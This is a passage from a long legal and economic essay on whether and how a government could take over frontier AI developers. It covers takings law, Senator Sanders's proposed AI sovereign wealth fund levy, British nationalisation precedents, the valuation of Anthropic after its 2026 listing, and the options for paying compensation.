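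Copying the weights is much harder to classify, because the developer still has them afterwards. Officials could argue that the developer had lost only one customer. The developer could cite *Monsanto*, in which the Court treated the right to exclude others as the core of a trade secret. Both arguments have some force, and no court has yet had to choose between them for an AI model.

The answer may depend on what the government does with its copy. If an intelligence agency ran the model on a secure network for its own purposes, the developer would lose the fees the agency might have paid and would face a somewhat higher risk of a leak. If the government gave the weights to a rival, or opened a free public service, the developer could lose most of the model's value. A statute that limited the permitted uses would therefore also limit any compensation due.

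Taking only the weights is also a poor substitute for taking the company. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. A government that took the weights but not the staff would soon need to train a successor itself or take the developer's next model.

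### Emergencies and public health

Musser notes two exceptions, both narrower than they sound, that might spare the government from paying. One covers emergencies, and the other gives states more room to regulate property that threatens public health.

At the end of 1941 the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. It paid for the fuel and equipment it used but not for the demolished buildings, and the Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that it owed nothing more. The Court also held that Virginia could order landowners to cut down cedar trees carrying a disease fatal to the local apple crop, and did not have to pay them what the living trees were worth (*Miller v. Schoene*, 1928). But the Court made the government pay for steamboats that the Union army commandeered in the Civil War, even though it accepted that there had been an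 emergency.

As a rough rule, the government can sometimes destroy dangerous property without paying, but it must pay for property it wants to use. It can also close a business without paying. During the Second World War, officials shut down gold mines so that the miners would mine something more useful. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that this was not a taking, because the government had never occupied or used the mines.

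The odd result for an AI developer is that the government might owe it nothing for an order to halt a training run or delete a dangerous model, but would probably have to pay for an order to hand the same model to the Pentagon. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a mild example of the first kind of order, the 2026 directives that made Anthropic take its Fable model offline. A government could not rely on these exceptions to acquire a company, because it would plainly intend to keep using the company.

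### Senator Sanders's bill

Most of the ownership proposals of 2026 would go further than borrowing a company or copying a file. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed one, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. Under the bill, each large AI company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50 per cent of the total. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a 10 per cent stake would shrink to 5 per cent. The Treasury would receive half of every class of stock, including any class that gives founders extra votes.

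Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund, so this is not quite the one-time tax its sponsors call it. Suppose a company worth $900 billion, half owned by the fund, raises another $100 billion from investors who pay a fair price. The company is now worth $1 trillion, and the new investors own 10 per cent of it. The fund keeps its 50 per cent, so the earlier private holders' share falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

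| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $450 billion | $500 billion |
| Earlier private holders | $450 billion | $400 billion |
| New investors | – | $100 billion |

Half of the new money has in effect gone to the fund, at the expense of the existing private shareholders. This would matter a good deal to companies that cover their losses by selling shares.

The levy would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. This covers developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, as well as businesses that run AI data centres, make chips for them or build advanced robots. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. The companies would therefore have to be worth about $14 trillion, far more than the roughly $1 trillion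 each that OpenAI and Anthropic hoped for when they filed to go public in June. According to the sponsors' summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, which looks far too short for a company like Google.

The president would nominate a commission of seven from congressional lists, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Those directors could put goals such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not challenge them for it. The private half of the company might therefore be worth less than half of the whole company's earlier value, and a claim for compensation would be correspondingly larger.

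The sponsors hope to distribute 5 per cent of the fund each year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, asks where the cash would come from. AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares and gradually lose its stake. The bill states that no distribution shall require the sale of shares, so a future Congress might have to choose between paying the distributions and keeping the fund's voting power.

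The Senate referred the bill, S. 4825, to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no later step. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In September a group of House members proposed a different levy, an excise tax on AI companies' revenue or on their tokens, the small pieces of text that models process (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rate would rise automatically with unemployment. Such a tax would raise money without making the government a shareholder, and would be much harder to challenge as a taking.

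### Voluntary stakes and failed companies

President Trump prefers a deal. Lichtenberg reports that on 5 June 2026 he described public stakes in AI companies as "a partnership in this revolution", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting something similar to officials for months. The R Street Institute notes reports that they had also discussed a share of profits instead of stock. In early July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was proposing that the government receive 5 per cent of each leading company. A company worth $1 trillion would give up $50 billion, a tenth of what it would surrender under Sanders's bill.

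The U.S. government already has some experience taking stakes in private companies. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20, including the chipmaker Intel. In May 2026 the administration announced $2 billion of investments in nine quantum-computing companies. Avi-Yonah suspects these investments had more to do with control than with profit.

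A company that freely gives or sells shares has no takings claim, but its freedom is harder to judge when the buyer also regulates it, awards it contracts and controls its exports. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach a form of corruption in which companies pay for lenient regulation. They expect it to produce nonvoting shares, or contracts that a later administration could quietly cancel. Sanders's bill grew out of their work, so they have a rival plan to promote, but their worry is reasonable, and Congress would at least have to debate a tax in public.

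Schneier and Nathan Sanders would wait for the companies to fail. In an essay Schneier posted in August 2026, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to satisfy investors, because training is expensive and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. If the companies do fail, the two want the government to turn the research side into something like the national laboratories and run the computing side as a public utility. They would not pay off executives or investors, and they would match salaries to the civil service's.

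This fits takings law better than one might expect. Shares in an insolvent company may be worthless, in which case the government owes the shareholders nothing, though lenders would still have claims on the assets. Congress similarly moved the bankrupt railways of the north-east into a new company, Conrail, in the 1970s. Litigation over what the railways' owners should get then went on for years.

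However, the plan depends on waiting until investors no longer think the companies are valuable, because a government that seized them earlier would owe the market price. The paper also admits that the companies' value lies in their staff, and that those unwilling to accept civil-service pay could leave. When the Dutch state took over a bankrupt chartered company in the 1790s, it got the company's territories, but a state that took over a bankrupt AI developer on these terms might get little more than ageing model weights and a lease on a data centre.

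Avi-Yonah would rather give the government a golden share, a special share that carries a veto over major decisions, as it has in US Steel. He likes the regulatory purpose of the share levy but thinks its ordinary voting rights are too weak. A golden share would take less of a company's financial value than a 50 per cent stake, so even if a court called it a taking, the government should owe less compensation. He also warns that a government with a large holding might be blamed for harm the companies did.

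### Whether a levy in shares is a taking

The law professor Ilya Somin argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the Sanders plan is an obvious taking. He reasons that stock is private property, and that seizing part of it is a taking just as seizing half of someone's house would be. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on a small part of her roof. In his view, calling the seizure a tax makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take anyone's house by calling it a tax payable in land. He adds that Sanders openly wants control of the companies as well as revenue.

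Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected this sort of challenge in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the article that first proposed the levy. The best reply is that a cash tax could leave shareholders in the same position, and the Supreme Court said in 2013 that it is beyond dispute that taxes are not takings. If Congress taxed half the value of each company in cash, a company could pay by issuing new shares and selling them. Its existing shareholders would then own half of it, just as they would under the bill. It is hard to see why the levy should be unconstitutional because the company hands over the shares instead of selling them first.

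The defenders also have a precedent. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on. Avi-Yonah mentions the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21 per cent corporate tax already makes the government effectively a partner in every profitable company, and that it might as well hold the shares.

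A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), weakens this reply. Under a New Deal programme to support prices, the Agriculture Department made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to any profit left after the government had disposed of the raisins. The government argued that it could have achieved the same result by limiting sales, but the Court answered that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends. The Court might therefore also reject the argument that the share levy is acceptable because a cash tax would have the same effect.

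The Court also distinguished the raisins, which belonged to the growers, from the oysters, which under Maryland law had belonged to the state, so the state could set conditions on taking them. The oyster packers could also pay in money instead of shells, a choice that Sanders's bill does not give companies.

A defender of the levy could still argue that shares differ from raisins because the companies would hand over newly created shares, so no existing owner would physically lose anything. A court that accepted this might treat the levy as a regulation and apply the *Penn Central* test, and courts have upheld regulations that cut a property's value by three-quarters. But the third part of the test is whether the government has in effect appropriated the property, and here it would get half the votes and half the profits.

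Somin probably has the stronger argument under current law, though the case is closer than he suggests. Congress could improve its chances in court by letting companies pay in either cash or shares, as Maryland did. But few companies could raise half their value in cash, so most would presumably choose shares anyway, and a court might take that into account.

A second constitutional problem is that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be absurd for an industry concentrated in a handful of them. The sponsors call their levy an excise tax on AI activity to avoid this rule. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think it is far from certain how widely the rule applies, but a tax that depends on who owns a company, and hardly at all on what the company does, invites a challenge that it is a direct tax.

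### The claim that AI belongs to everyone

Sanders also argues that the public already has a right to part of these companies, because their models learned from books, code and conversations that millions of people produced. The bill's findings call AI "a public resource". If courts accepted that description, AI would look more like Maryland's oysters than like the growers' raisins. Burke could say that Parliament was taking back something it had granted to a chartered company. Sanders cannot say that about AI developers, but he can say that the public supplied their essential material.

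Somin replies that this would justify confiscating almost anything, since every house and refrigerator also depends on knowledge that other people accumulated. Authors can sue for damages if AI companies used their copyrighted work illegally, and he points out that transferring shares to the government would not compensate them.

The defenders have a fair answer to his first point. Somebody who builds a refrigerator uses general knowledge, but an AI company copies particular works in enormous quantities, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz say its models would be worthless without them. People who suffered the loss can sometimes take payment in shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's earlier article mentions a settlement that gave a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, a facial-recognition company, to people whose data it had collected.

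His second point is harder to answer. Clearview agreed to its settlement, and the stake went to the people with a claim. A novelist whose books helped to train a model has a better claim than a neighbour who never wrote anything, yet both would get the same cheque from Sanders's fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the companies also drew on things that everyone shares equally, such as faces and voices. That is a decent moral reason to tax the industry and spread the proceeds widely. It does not give the government legal title to half of the companies, and Congress cannot create that title by asserting it in a bill's findings. In 1980 the Supreme Court told Florida that a state may not turn private property into public property just by declaring it so.

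### Britain and Europe

A British government would have more room to decide the price. In 1977 Parliament nationalised the aircraft and shipbuilding industries and fixed the compensation by formula. For companies not listed on the stock exchange, valuers estimated what the shares would have sold for there between September 1973 and February 1974, more than three years before the state took over. The owners got nothing for growth after that period, and inflation had greatly reduced the real value of the compensation. Several of them, including the shipbuilder Sir William Lithgow, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

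They lost on every point. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986) the court held that compensation must be reasonably related to the property's value, but that a state pursuing economic reform or social justice may pay less than full market value. It would accept Parliament's choice of method unless that choice was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Such a formula would suit a government that wanted to nationalise an AI developer without paying for the latest rise in its share price. In the United States an owner could ask a court to reject the formula's result and award the market value.

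Britain went further with Northern Rock, a bank it rescued in 2007 and nationalised in 2008. Parliament told the valuer to assume the bank had lost all public support, and he valued the shares at nothing. The European court rejected the shareholders' complaint in 2012. Schneier and Nathan Sanders might find this a more useful precedent than anything in American law.

Parliament can cancel a debt after a court has recognised it. British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese, as American forces had done in Manila. Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the company was entitled to compensation, and the next year Parliament passed an Act abolishing the claim.

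## Putting a price on an AI developer and choosing how to pay

A government that owes market value for an AI developer can now consult a public share price. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI developer to list its shares on a stock exchange. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) put the final total at $93.5 billion, not counting $26 billion of stock that it sold privately to seven chip and cloud companies.

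OpenAI is still private, so its value depends on what a few investors agree to pay in each funding round. The latest round valued it at $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it first sought, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In March the valuation was $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). Investors in the latest round bought less than 1 per cent of the company. Such investors usually get preferred shares, which are paid out before ordinary shares if the company fails, so applying their price to every share tends to overstate the company's value.

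### One share price, several valuations

Reports of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of public trading ranged from $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*) to $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times). Both used a share price of about $97 but counted different shares.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) uses the company's filing of 10 November, in which the company expected 13.09 billion shares to exist after the sale. At $97.17 each, those shares are worth $1.27 trillion. The count leaves out 1.77 billion shares that people could buy under options and about 1.07 billion restricted stock units, which mostly turn into shares once an employee has stayed long enough. The higher valuation implies a "fully diluted" count of about 18 billion, so it must also include about 2 billion other potential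 shares. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found headlines reporting valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion for a single proposed price range.

| | Share price | Value on 13.09 billion shares | Value on 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| First-day close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
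| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| Close on 3 December | $121.04 | $1.58 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

(The low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and the December price from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).)

A settlement should therefore fix a price per share and pay it only on shares that somebody owns. For each option, the government would owe the share price minus what the holder must pay to exercise it. It would owe nothing on shares the company had set aside but not promised to anyone. The examples below use a total price of $1.5 trillion, which is probably a little high at $83 a share.

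### Why the market price is only a starting point

Anthropic and its early holders sold 1.13 billion shares to the public, less than a tenth of the total, so trades in a small part of the company set the price for all of it. Moadel (2026) points out in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* that insiders could push the price down once their lock-ups (promises not to sell for a time) expire. Purchases by index funds could raise it. JPMorgan expected these funds to buy $12.7 billion of the shares if Anthropic joined the Nasdaq 100, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), and the exchange has since said that the company will join on 21 December.

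In ordinary takeovers, buyers often pay 20 to 40 per cent above the market price to get control of the company. A 30 per cent premium on $1.5 trillion would be $450 billion. But Anthropic's public shareholders have little control to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. The founders might ask to be paid for giving up that control, and a valuer would have no market price to go by.

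The choice of valuation date could matter more than any of this. Anthropic's share price rose 64 per cent between its low in late November and its close on 3 December, although nobody had announced a takeover. With 18 billion shares, that rise added about $850 billion to the company's market value. Averaging the price over several months, as Britain did for its shipbuilders, would help, but Anthropic's shares have been trading for only two weeks.

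News of a takeover would also move the share price, up if investors expected generous terms and down if they expected a bad deal. American law tries to exclude both effects from compensation. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Californian landowners could not charge the government for a rise in land prices caused by the government's own project. In 1961 it said that a government could not pay less for a property because its own threat to take it had lowered the value.

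This is fairly easy with land, because a valuer can look at similar land outside the project. A valuer of Anthropic could start from the last price before the first serious report of a takeover, then adjust it by the movement in other AI shares since. But a threat to nationalise Anthropic would probably lower other AI companies' share prices too. The valuer would then attribute to the market a fall that the government had caused, and the shareholders would get too little. The valuer would also lack a clean starting date. Politicians were arguing about public stakes in June, five months before Anthropic had a share price, so every price since the listing may already include some allowance for a takeover.

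The government does not have to pay for value that it created itself or could lawfully withdraw. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay the part of a tugboat's price that came from its own wartime need for tugs. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Court held that the government did not have to pay ranchers for the value their land gained from grazing permits on neighboring public land, since it could cancel those permits.

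An AI developer's value might depend on government permission in a similar way. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. If Congress took over the company because it thought this work too dangerous for a private company, it could argue that it need not pay for profits it was entitled to forbid. The argument would be fair if the government then stopped the work, but not if it continued the work itself.

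A government should not gain from its own unlawful acts either. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an August 2026 ruling by a federal court in California that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. A valuer should add back the value of any business Anthropic lost because of the designation.

### Paying for a working business

In 1942 the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, and it kept the plant for more than three years. The government was willing to pay rent for the building and machines, but not to compensate Kimball for its regular customers, who had found other laundries. A government that takes a shop's premises does not normally have to pay for the business, because the owner can move it somewhere else. But Kimball had no other plant, and in 1949 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four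 that the company could also claim for the lost customers.

A government that took the whole of an AI developer would therefore owe its going-concern value. The Court limited this to value that the owner could have passed on to a buyer, a limit that is hard to apply to staff. Anthropic does not own its researchers, but buyers of its shares are paying largely for models those researchers have not yet trained.

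The share price already allows for some employees leaving. More would probably leave under government ownership, some on principle and others because they would no longer have shares that might rise in value. American courts base compensation on what the owner lost, not what the taker gained, so the government would have to pay for the whole team even if half of it resigned soon after. Persuading employees to stay would cost extra. The 1.07 billion restricted stock units, worth about $89 billion at the offer price, give some idea of the amount.

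The government would also inherit the company's contracts for computing power. Mowshowitz puts these at roughly $800 billion, and Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, later put infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion. Cirrone and Chu (2026) report in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that Anthropic cannot cancel these deals and that the money from the listing covers about the first year of its computing costs.

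A valuer should not deduct the $800 billion from the price, because investors knew about the contracts when they bought the shares. But a government that paid the shareholders $1.5 trillion would still owe the suppliers $800 billion over the following years, for computing power it might not want. If it broke the contracts, the suppliers could normally claim the difference between the agreed price and what another customer would pay. If the market price of computing had fallen by 30 per cent, their claims could reach $240 billion.

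But the buyer would also get a great deal of cash. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, by Mowshowitz's account, and then received about $118 billion from its two share sales.

### What the shares would be worth without public support

Northern Rock's shareholders got nothing because the valuer had to ignore all public support. When the government nationalised the bank, its shares were still trading at about 90 pence, but tens of billions of pounds in loans from the Bank of England were keeping it open. Without those loans, it would have closed almost at once. The shareholders argued that the bank was solvent and merely short of cash. The English courts answered that the shares had kept a price only because of public money, and that the government did not have to pay for the effect of its own help.

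A lawsuit over the American insurer AIG ended similarly. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion and demanded 79.9 per cent of its shares in return. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to take the shares, but awarded Starr nothing because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. An appeal court later threw out the claim on the ground that only AIG could have brought it.

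Neither case helps a government much against Anthropic today. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company does not rely on public loans to stay open. OpenAI looks weaker. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent below the company's own target. But OpenAI depends on private investors, and a valuer could not assume that they would all stop funding it.

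This would change if a developer accepted a public guarantee for its data-centre debts. Suppose its shares then traded at a total of $500 billion. If a valuer thought the developer had a one-in-four chance of surviving without the guarantee, and that its shares would be worth $400 billion if it did, the valuer would put them at $100 billion. A government that offers such help should write the valuation rule into the same agreement. Parliament wrote Northern Rock's rule months after the rescue, when people had already bought shares in the hope of a higher payout.

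### Who would have a claim

Anthropic's owners include the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed, whose stakes are worth about $25 billion each (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Amazon has been an investor and a lender. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists $8 billion of Amazon's convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, as well as a credit facility and an option to invest up to $5 billion more. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a planned $36 billion debt deal in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

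The table assumes that the government buys the whole company and keeps it running.

| Claimant | Claim against the government |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | Yes, for the market value of their shares |
| Founders | Yes for their ordinary shares; uncertain for their control |
| Staff | Yes for shares and for options they can already use; doubtful for stock they have not yet earned |
| Lenders | Not unless the government takes their collateral; the company still owes them |
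| Computing suppliers | Not unless the government seizes their equipment; the company must still honour its contracts |
| Customers | No; at most a refund from the company |
| People with legal settlements | No; the company must still pay them |

The last row includes the authors who sued Anthropic over its use of their books. AllMind records that they received a first payment of $450 million in August 2026 and that a second is due by September 2027.

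If the government took only the weights and the data centres, the remaining company would have debts, a lawsuit and no business. Any compensation would go first to its creditors, including lenders and suppliers, and the shareholders would get what was left. Shareholders should therefore prefer that the government buy their shares, while a supplier may not mind either way as long as it is paid. Some companies are both shareholders and suppliers. Google and Microsoft both bought shares in November, and Google also makes chips that Anthropic uses, so Google might accept a lower price for its shares if the government promised to keep buying computing power.

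Staff with unvested stock have a weak legal claim to compensation, but there are good practical reasons to pay them. The same was true of the Hudson's Bay Company's officers. Cancelling the stock would save a government up to $89 billion at the offer price, but it might lose staff whose work was part of what it had bought.

### Cash and government bonds

Cash is the simplest way to pay, but the government would have to borrow it. The United States spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year and borrowed about $1.8 trillion of that, so a $1.5 trillion purchase would nearly double a year's borrowing. Ten-year government bonds yielded 5.02 per cent on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua. At that rate the interest would be about $75 billion a year.

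Paying cash would transfer all the risk from the former owners to the government, which would lose out if the company lost its value soon after the sale. Early signs of this would be senior researchers resigning in the first few months, or delays to the next model while rivals released theirs.

The government could instead give its bonds to the shareholders, as Britain did when it nationalised the railways in 1948. The Treasury would not have to find buyers, but many shareholders would sell at once, so the bonds would reach the market anyway. An American court would also look at the bonds' market value, so the government could not save money by issuing bonds with a high face value and a low interest rate.

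Bondholders lose money when interest rates or prices rise. If yields went from 5 to 7 per cent, a thirty-year bond paying 5 per cent would lose a quarter of its market value. Britain's railway shareholders received stock paying 3 per cent, and within a few years it traded well below its face value. If investors priced the new bonds below existing government bonds of the same length, that would be an early warning that the market could not easily absorb them.

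### A guaranteed income on East India terms

Parliament gave the East India Company's proprietors a yearly payment of 5.25 per cent of a fixed redemption price, backed by a security fund of one-sixth of that price. For an AI developer priced at $1.5 trillion, the same terms would mean $78.75 billion a year for forty years, then a redemption payment of $1.5 trillion, with a security fund of $250 billion.

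| Compared with | Amount | $78.75 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on $1.5 trillion at 5.02% | $75.3 billion | 105% |
| US federal spending, 2025 | About $7 trillion | 1.1% |
| US federal net interest, 2025 | About $970 billion | 8% |
| Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate | $67.2 billion | 117% |
| Anthropic's operating profit at the same rate | $7.4 billion | More than ten times |

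The federal government could afford this, at only slightly more than the cost of borrowing the money at today's rates, but Anthropic could not. The last two rows use Mowshowitz's figures for the third quarter, revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. At that margin, the company would need revenue of about $716 billion a year to cover the payment from its profits. Revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, so it could reach that level, but taxpayers would pay the difference until it did.

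Under the formula used for the East India stock, the promise would be worth $1.56 trillion at an interest rate of 5.02 per cent, a little more than the price, and $1.15 trillion at 7 per cent. Investors would pay the higher figure only if they trusted the promise as much as a government bond.

A government that wanted Anthropic to keep running would have to find money for the security fund outside the company. In 1833 the fund came from the chartered company's own assets. Anthropic appears to have enough to do the same, since its cash before the listing plus the money from its share sales comes to $249 billion, almost exactly one-sixth of $1.5 trillion, but it needs that money for its computing bills.

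A fund of $250 billion invested at 5.02 per cent would grow to about $1.77 trillion in forty years, more than enough to redeem the whole promise. It would reach only about $950 billion at the 3.4 per cent that the East India fund earned. If the fund held US government bonds, its assets would also be promises from the same government that owed the income. To protect the former owners, the fund would need independent trustees with a legal right to pay those owners when the Treasury did not.

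British prices changed little in the forty years after 1833, so inflation is a bigger danger now than it was then. At 3 per cent inflation, the last yearly payment would buy what $24 billion buys now, and the $1.5 trillion paid at the end would be worth about $460 billion in today's money. Linking the payments to prices would solve this, but the starting rate would have to be much lower than 5.25 per cent.

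A later Congress might also resent paying billions to the former owners of models that nobody had used for decades. Congress has broken this sort of promise before. In 1933 it cancelled the clause in federal bonds that let holders demand payment in gold. The Supreme Court held in *Perry v. United States* (1935) that Congress had no power to do so, but gave the bondholder nothing because he could not show a loss. The first sign of trouble would be a lasting gap between the yields on the guaranteed income and on ordinary government bonds. A later and clearer sign would be borrowing from the security fund or a special tax on the payments.

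### Less cash and a share of the revenue

The Hudson's Bay Company took a modest sum in cash and kept a twentieth of the best farmland. An equivalent deal for Anthropic might be $500 billion in cash and 10 per cent of its revenue for twenty years. Borrowing the cash would cost the government about $25 billion a year in interest. The table shows the value of the whole package if revenue were the same every year, with the revenue payments discounted at 8 per cent because they are uncertain.

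| Yearly revenue | Yearly payment | Present value of twenty payments | Total with the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67 billion, the third-quarter rate | $6.7 billion | $66 billion | $566 billion |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $491 billion | $991 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $982 billion | $1.48 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | $1.96 trillion | $2.46 trillion |

The former owners would get the equivalent of $1.5 trillion only if revenue averaged about $1 trillion a year, fifteen times the current rate. Revenue would take years to reach that level, so it would later have to rise well above it to make up for the delay. The share price already assumes growth on roughly this scale. Owners who believe in that growth should be willing to take the deal, and if the growth never comes, the government will have saved more than $900 billion.

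At an 11 per cent margin, paying out 10 per cent of revenue would take nearly all the profit, so a larger share could make the government lose money on every sale. A share of profit would avoid this, but the government could easily eliminate profits by cutting prices or moving other departments' costs on to the company's books.

Revenue is harder to hide, though the government could still reduce it. A government that owned an AI developer could use its models for defence work and charge itself nothing, while Canada had no comparable way to reduce the Hudson's Bay Company's land. The contract would need to set a price for the government's own use, perhaps the price outside customers pay. It would also need to cover what happens if officials withdraw a model for safety reasons. Without a minimum payment, the former owners would bear the whole loss and would have good reason to lobby against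 safety restrictions. With a high minimum, the government might hesitate to withdraw a model whose revenue covered its costs.

This form of payment is most likely to fail through a drawn-out dispute over accounts. Early signs would be government users getting a rising share of the models' work for free, or auditors and officials disagreeing about what counts as revenue in the first year.

An American government could not simply impose such a deal. In 1974 the Supreme Court let Congress pay the owners of the bankrupt north-eastern railways in Conrail shares, but only because they could sue for cash if the shares turned out to be worth too little. Former owners of an AI developer would have the same right unless they had agreed to the terms.

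### Taking first and fixing the price later

The government could also take the company immediately and let a court or arbitrators settle the price. This suits an emergency, and nobody has to agree on a price in a week when the shares have moved by a third. But the settlement can take years. Conrail took over Penn Central's railway lines in April 1976, and the government settled with Penn Central for $2.1 billion only in late 1980.

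Interest would run at $75 billion a year, so a dispute as long as Penn Central's would add more than $300 billion to the state's bill. If the law allowed no interest, as the Cave commission allowed none to the British South Africa Company, the owners would bear that cost instead. But an American court would almost certainly require the state to pay interest.

The arbitrators would have to decide what the company would have been worth if the government had left it alone. By then its staff might have scattered, its models would be out of date, and the government would hold most of the records. An early advance of part of the price would limit the harm to small shareholders, who cannot wait as long as a venture capital fund. Written instructions would also limit that harm if they settled the valuation date, the share count and how to treat public support before the takeover. If the two sides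 could not agree on even those instructions, their valuations would probably be hundreds of billions of dollars apart, and the government should expect years of litigation with no limit on what it might owe.

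## How expected compensation changes what investors do beforehand

A government would settle the price of an AI developer during a takeover or years afterwards, but investors have to guess it much earlier, when they decide whether to fund the next model. An investor who is sure of getting the full market price can ignore the risk of a takeover, while one who expects nothing has to treat it like any other risk of losing money. Economists and law professors have argued since the 1960s about which attitude a government should want investors to have, mostly using examples about land.

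### When a promise of payment leads to waste

*The Taking of Land* (1984), by Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro, considers a landowner deciding how much to build on a plot that the government might later take for another use, in which case the building would be lost. She ought to allow for that risk, as she would for a flood, and build less. If the government promises to pay the market value of whatever it takes, she will ignore the risk and build too much. This is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss.

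Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 115 if it stays in private hands. There is a 20 per cent chance that the state will take it over, which would make it worthless to everybody. On average the project produces 92, so nobody should build it. But an investor who will receive 115 either way builds it and makes a profit of 15. Taxpayers lose 23 on average (a fifth of 115), which leaves the country as a whole 8 worse off.

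Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro found that compensation does not encourage wasteful investment if its size does not depend on what the owner builds. The fixed price that Parliament set for East India stock in 1833 came close to this, because conquering another province could not raise it. A fixed sum paid only to people who build can still encourage waste. A promise of 50 on those terms would raise the investor's average return from 92 to 102, and the wasteful project would go ahead.

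Louis Kaplow extended the argument to legal changes in general in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). To an investor, the risk that a government will ban a product is much like the risk that customers will stop wanting it, and few people think the state should compensate investors when demand falls. Kaplow thought investors should protect themselves by spreading their money or buying insurance. An insurer can charge more for a riskier project, so the investor still has a reason to avoid it. A pension fund with a few AI shares can follow this advice more easily than founders and staff, who may have most of their wealth in one developer.

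### When the state can use what it takes

The case against payment depends on the project becoming worthless once the state takes it. If it is still worth 115 under state ownership, the country gets 115 whoever owns it, so somebody should spend the 100 to build it. But an investor who expects no payment would get only 92 on average, and will not build it.

| | Investor's average return without payment | Investor's average return with full payment | Average value to the country |
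|---|---|---|---|
| Project becomes worthless after a takeover | 92 | 115 | 92 |
| Project keeps its value after a takeover | 92 | 115 | 115 |

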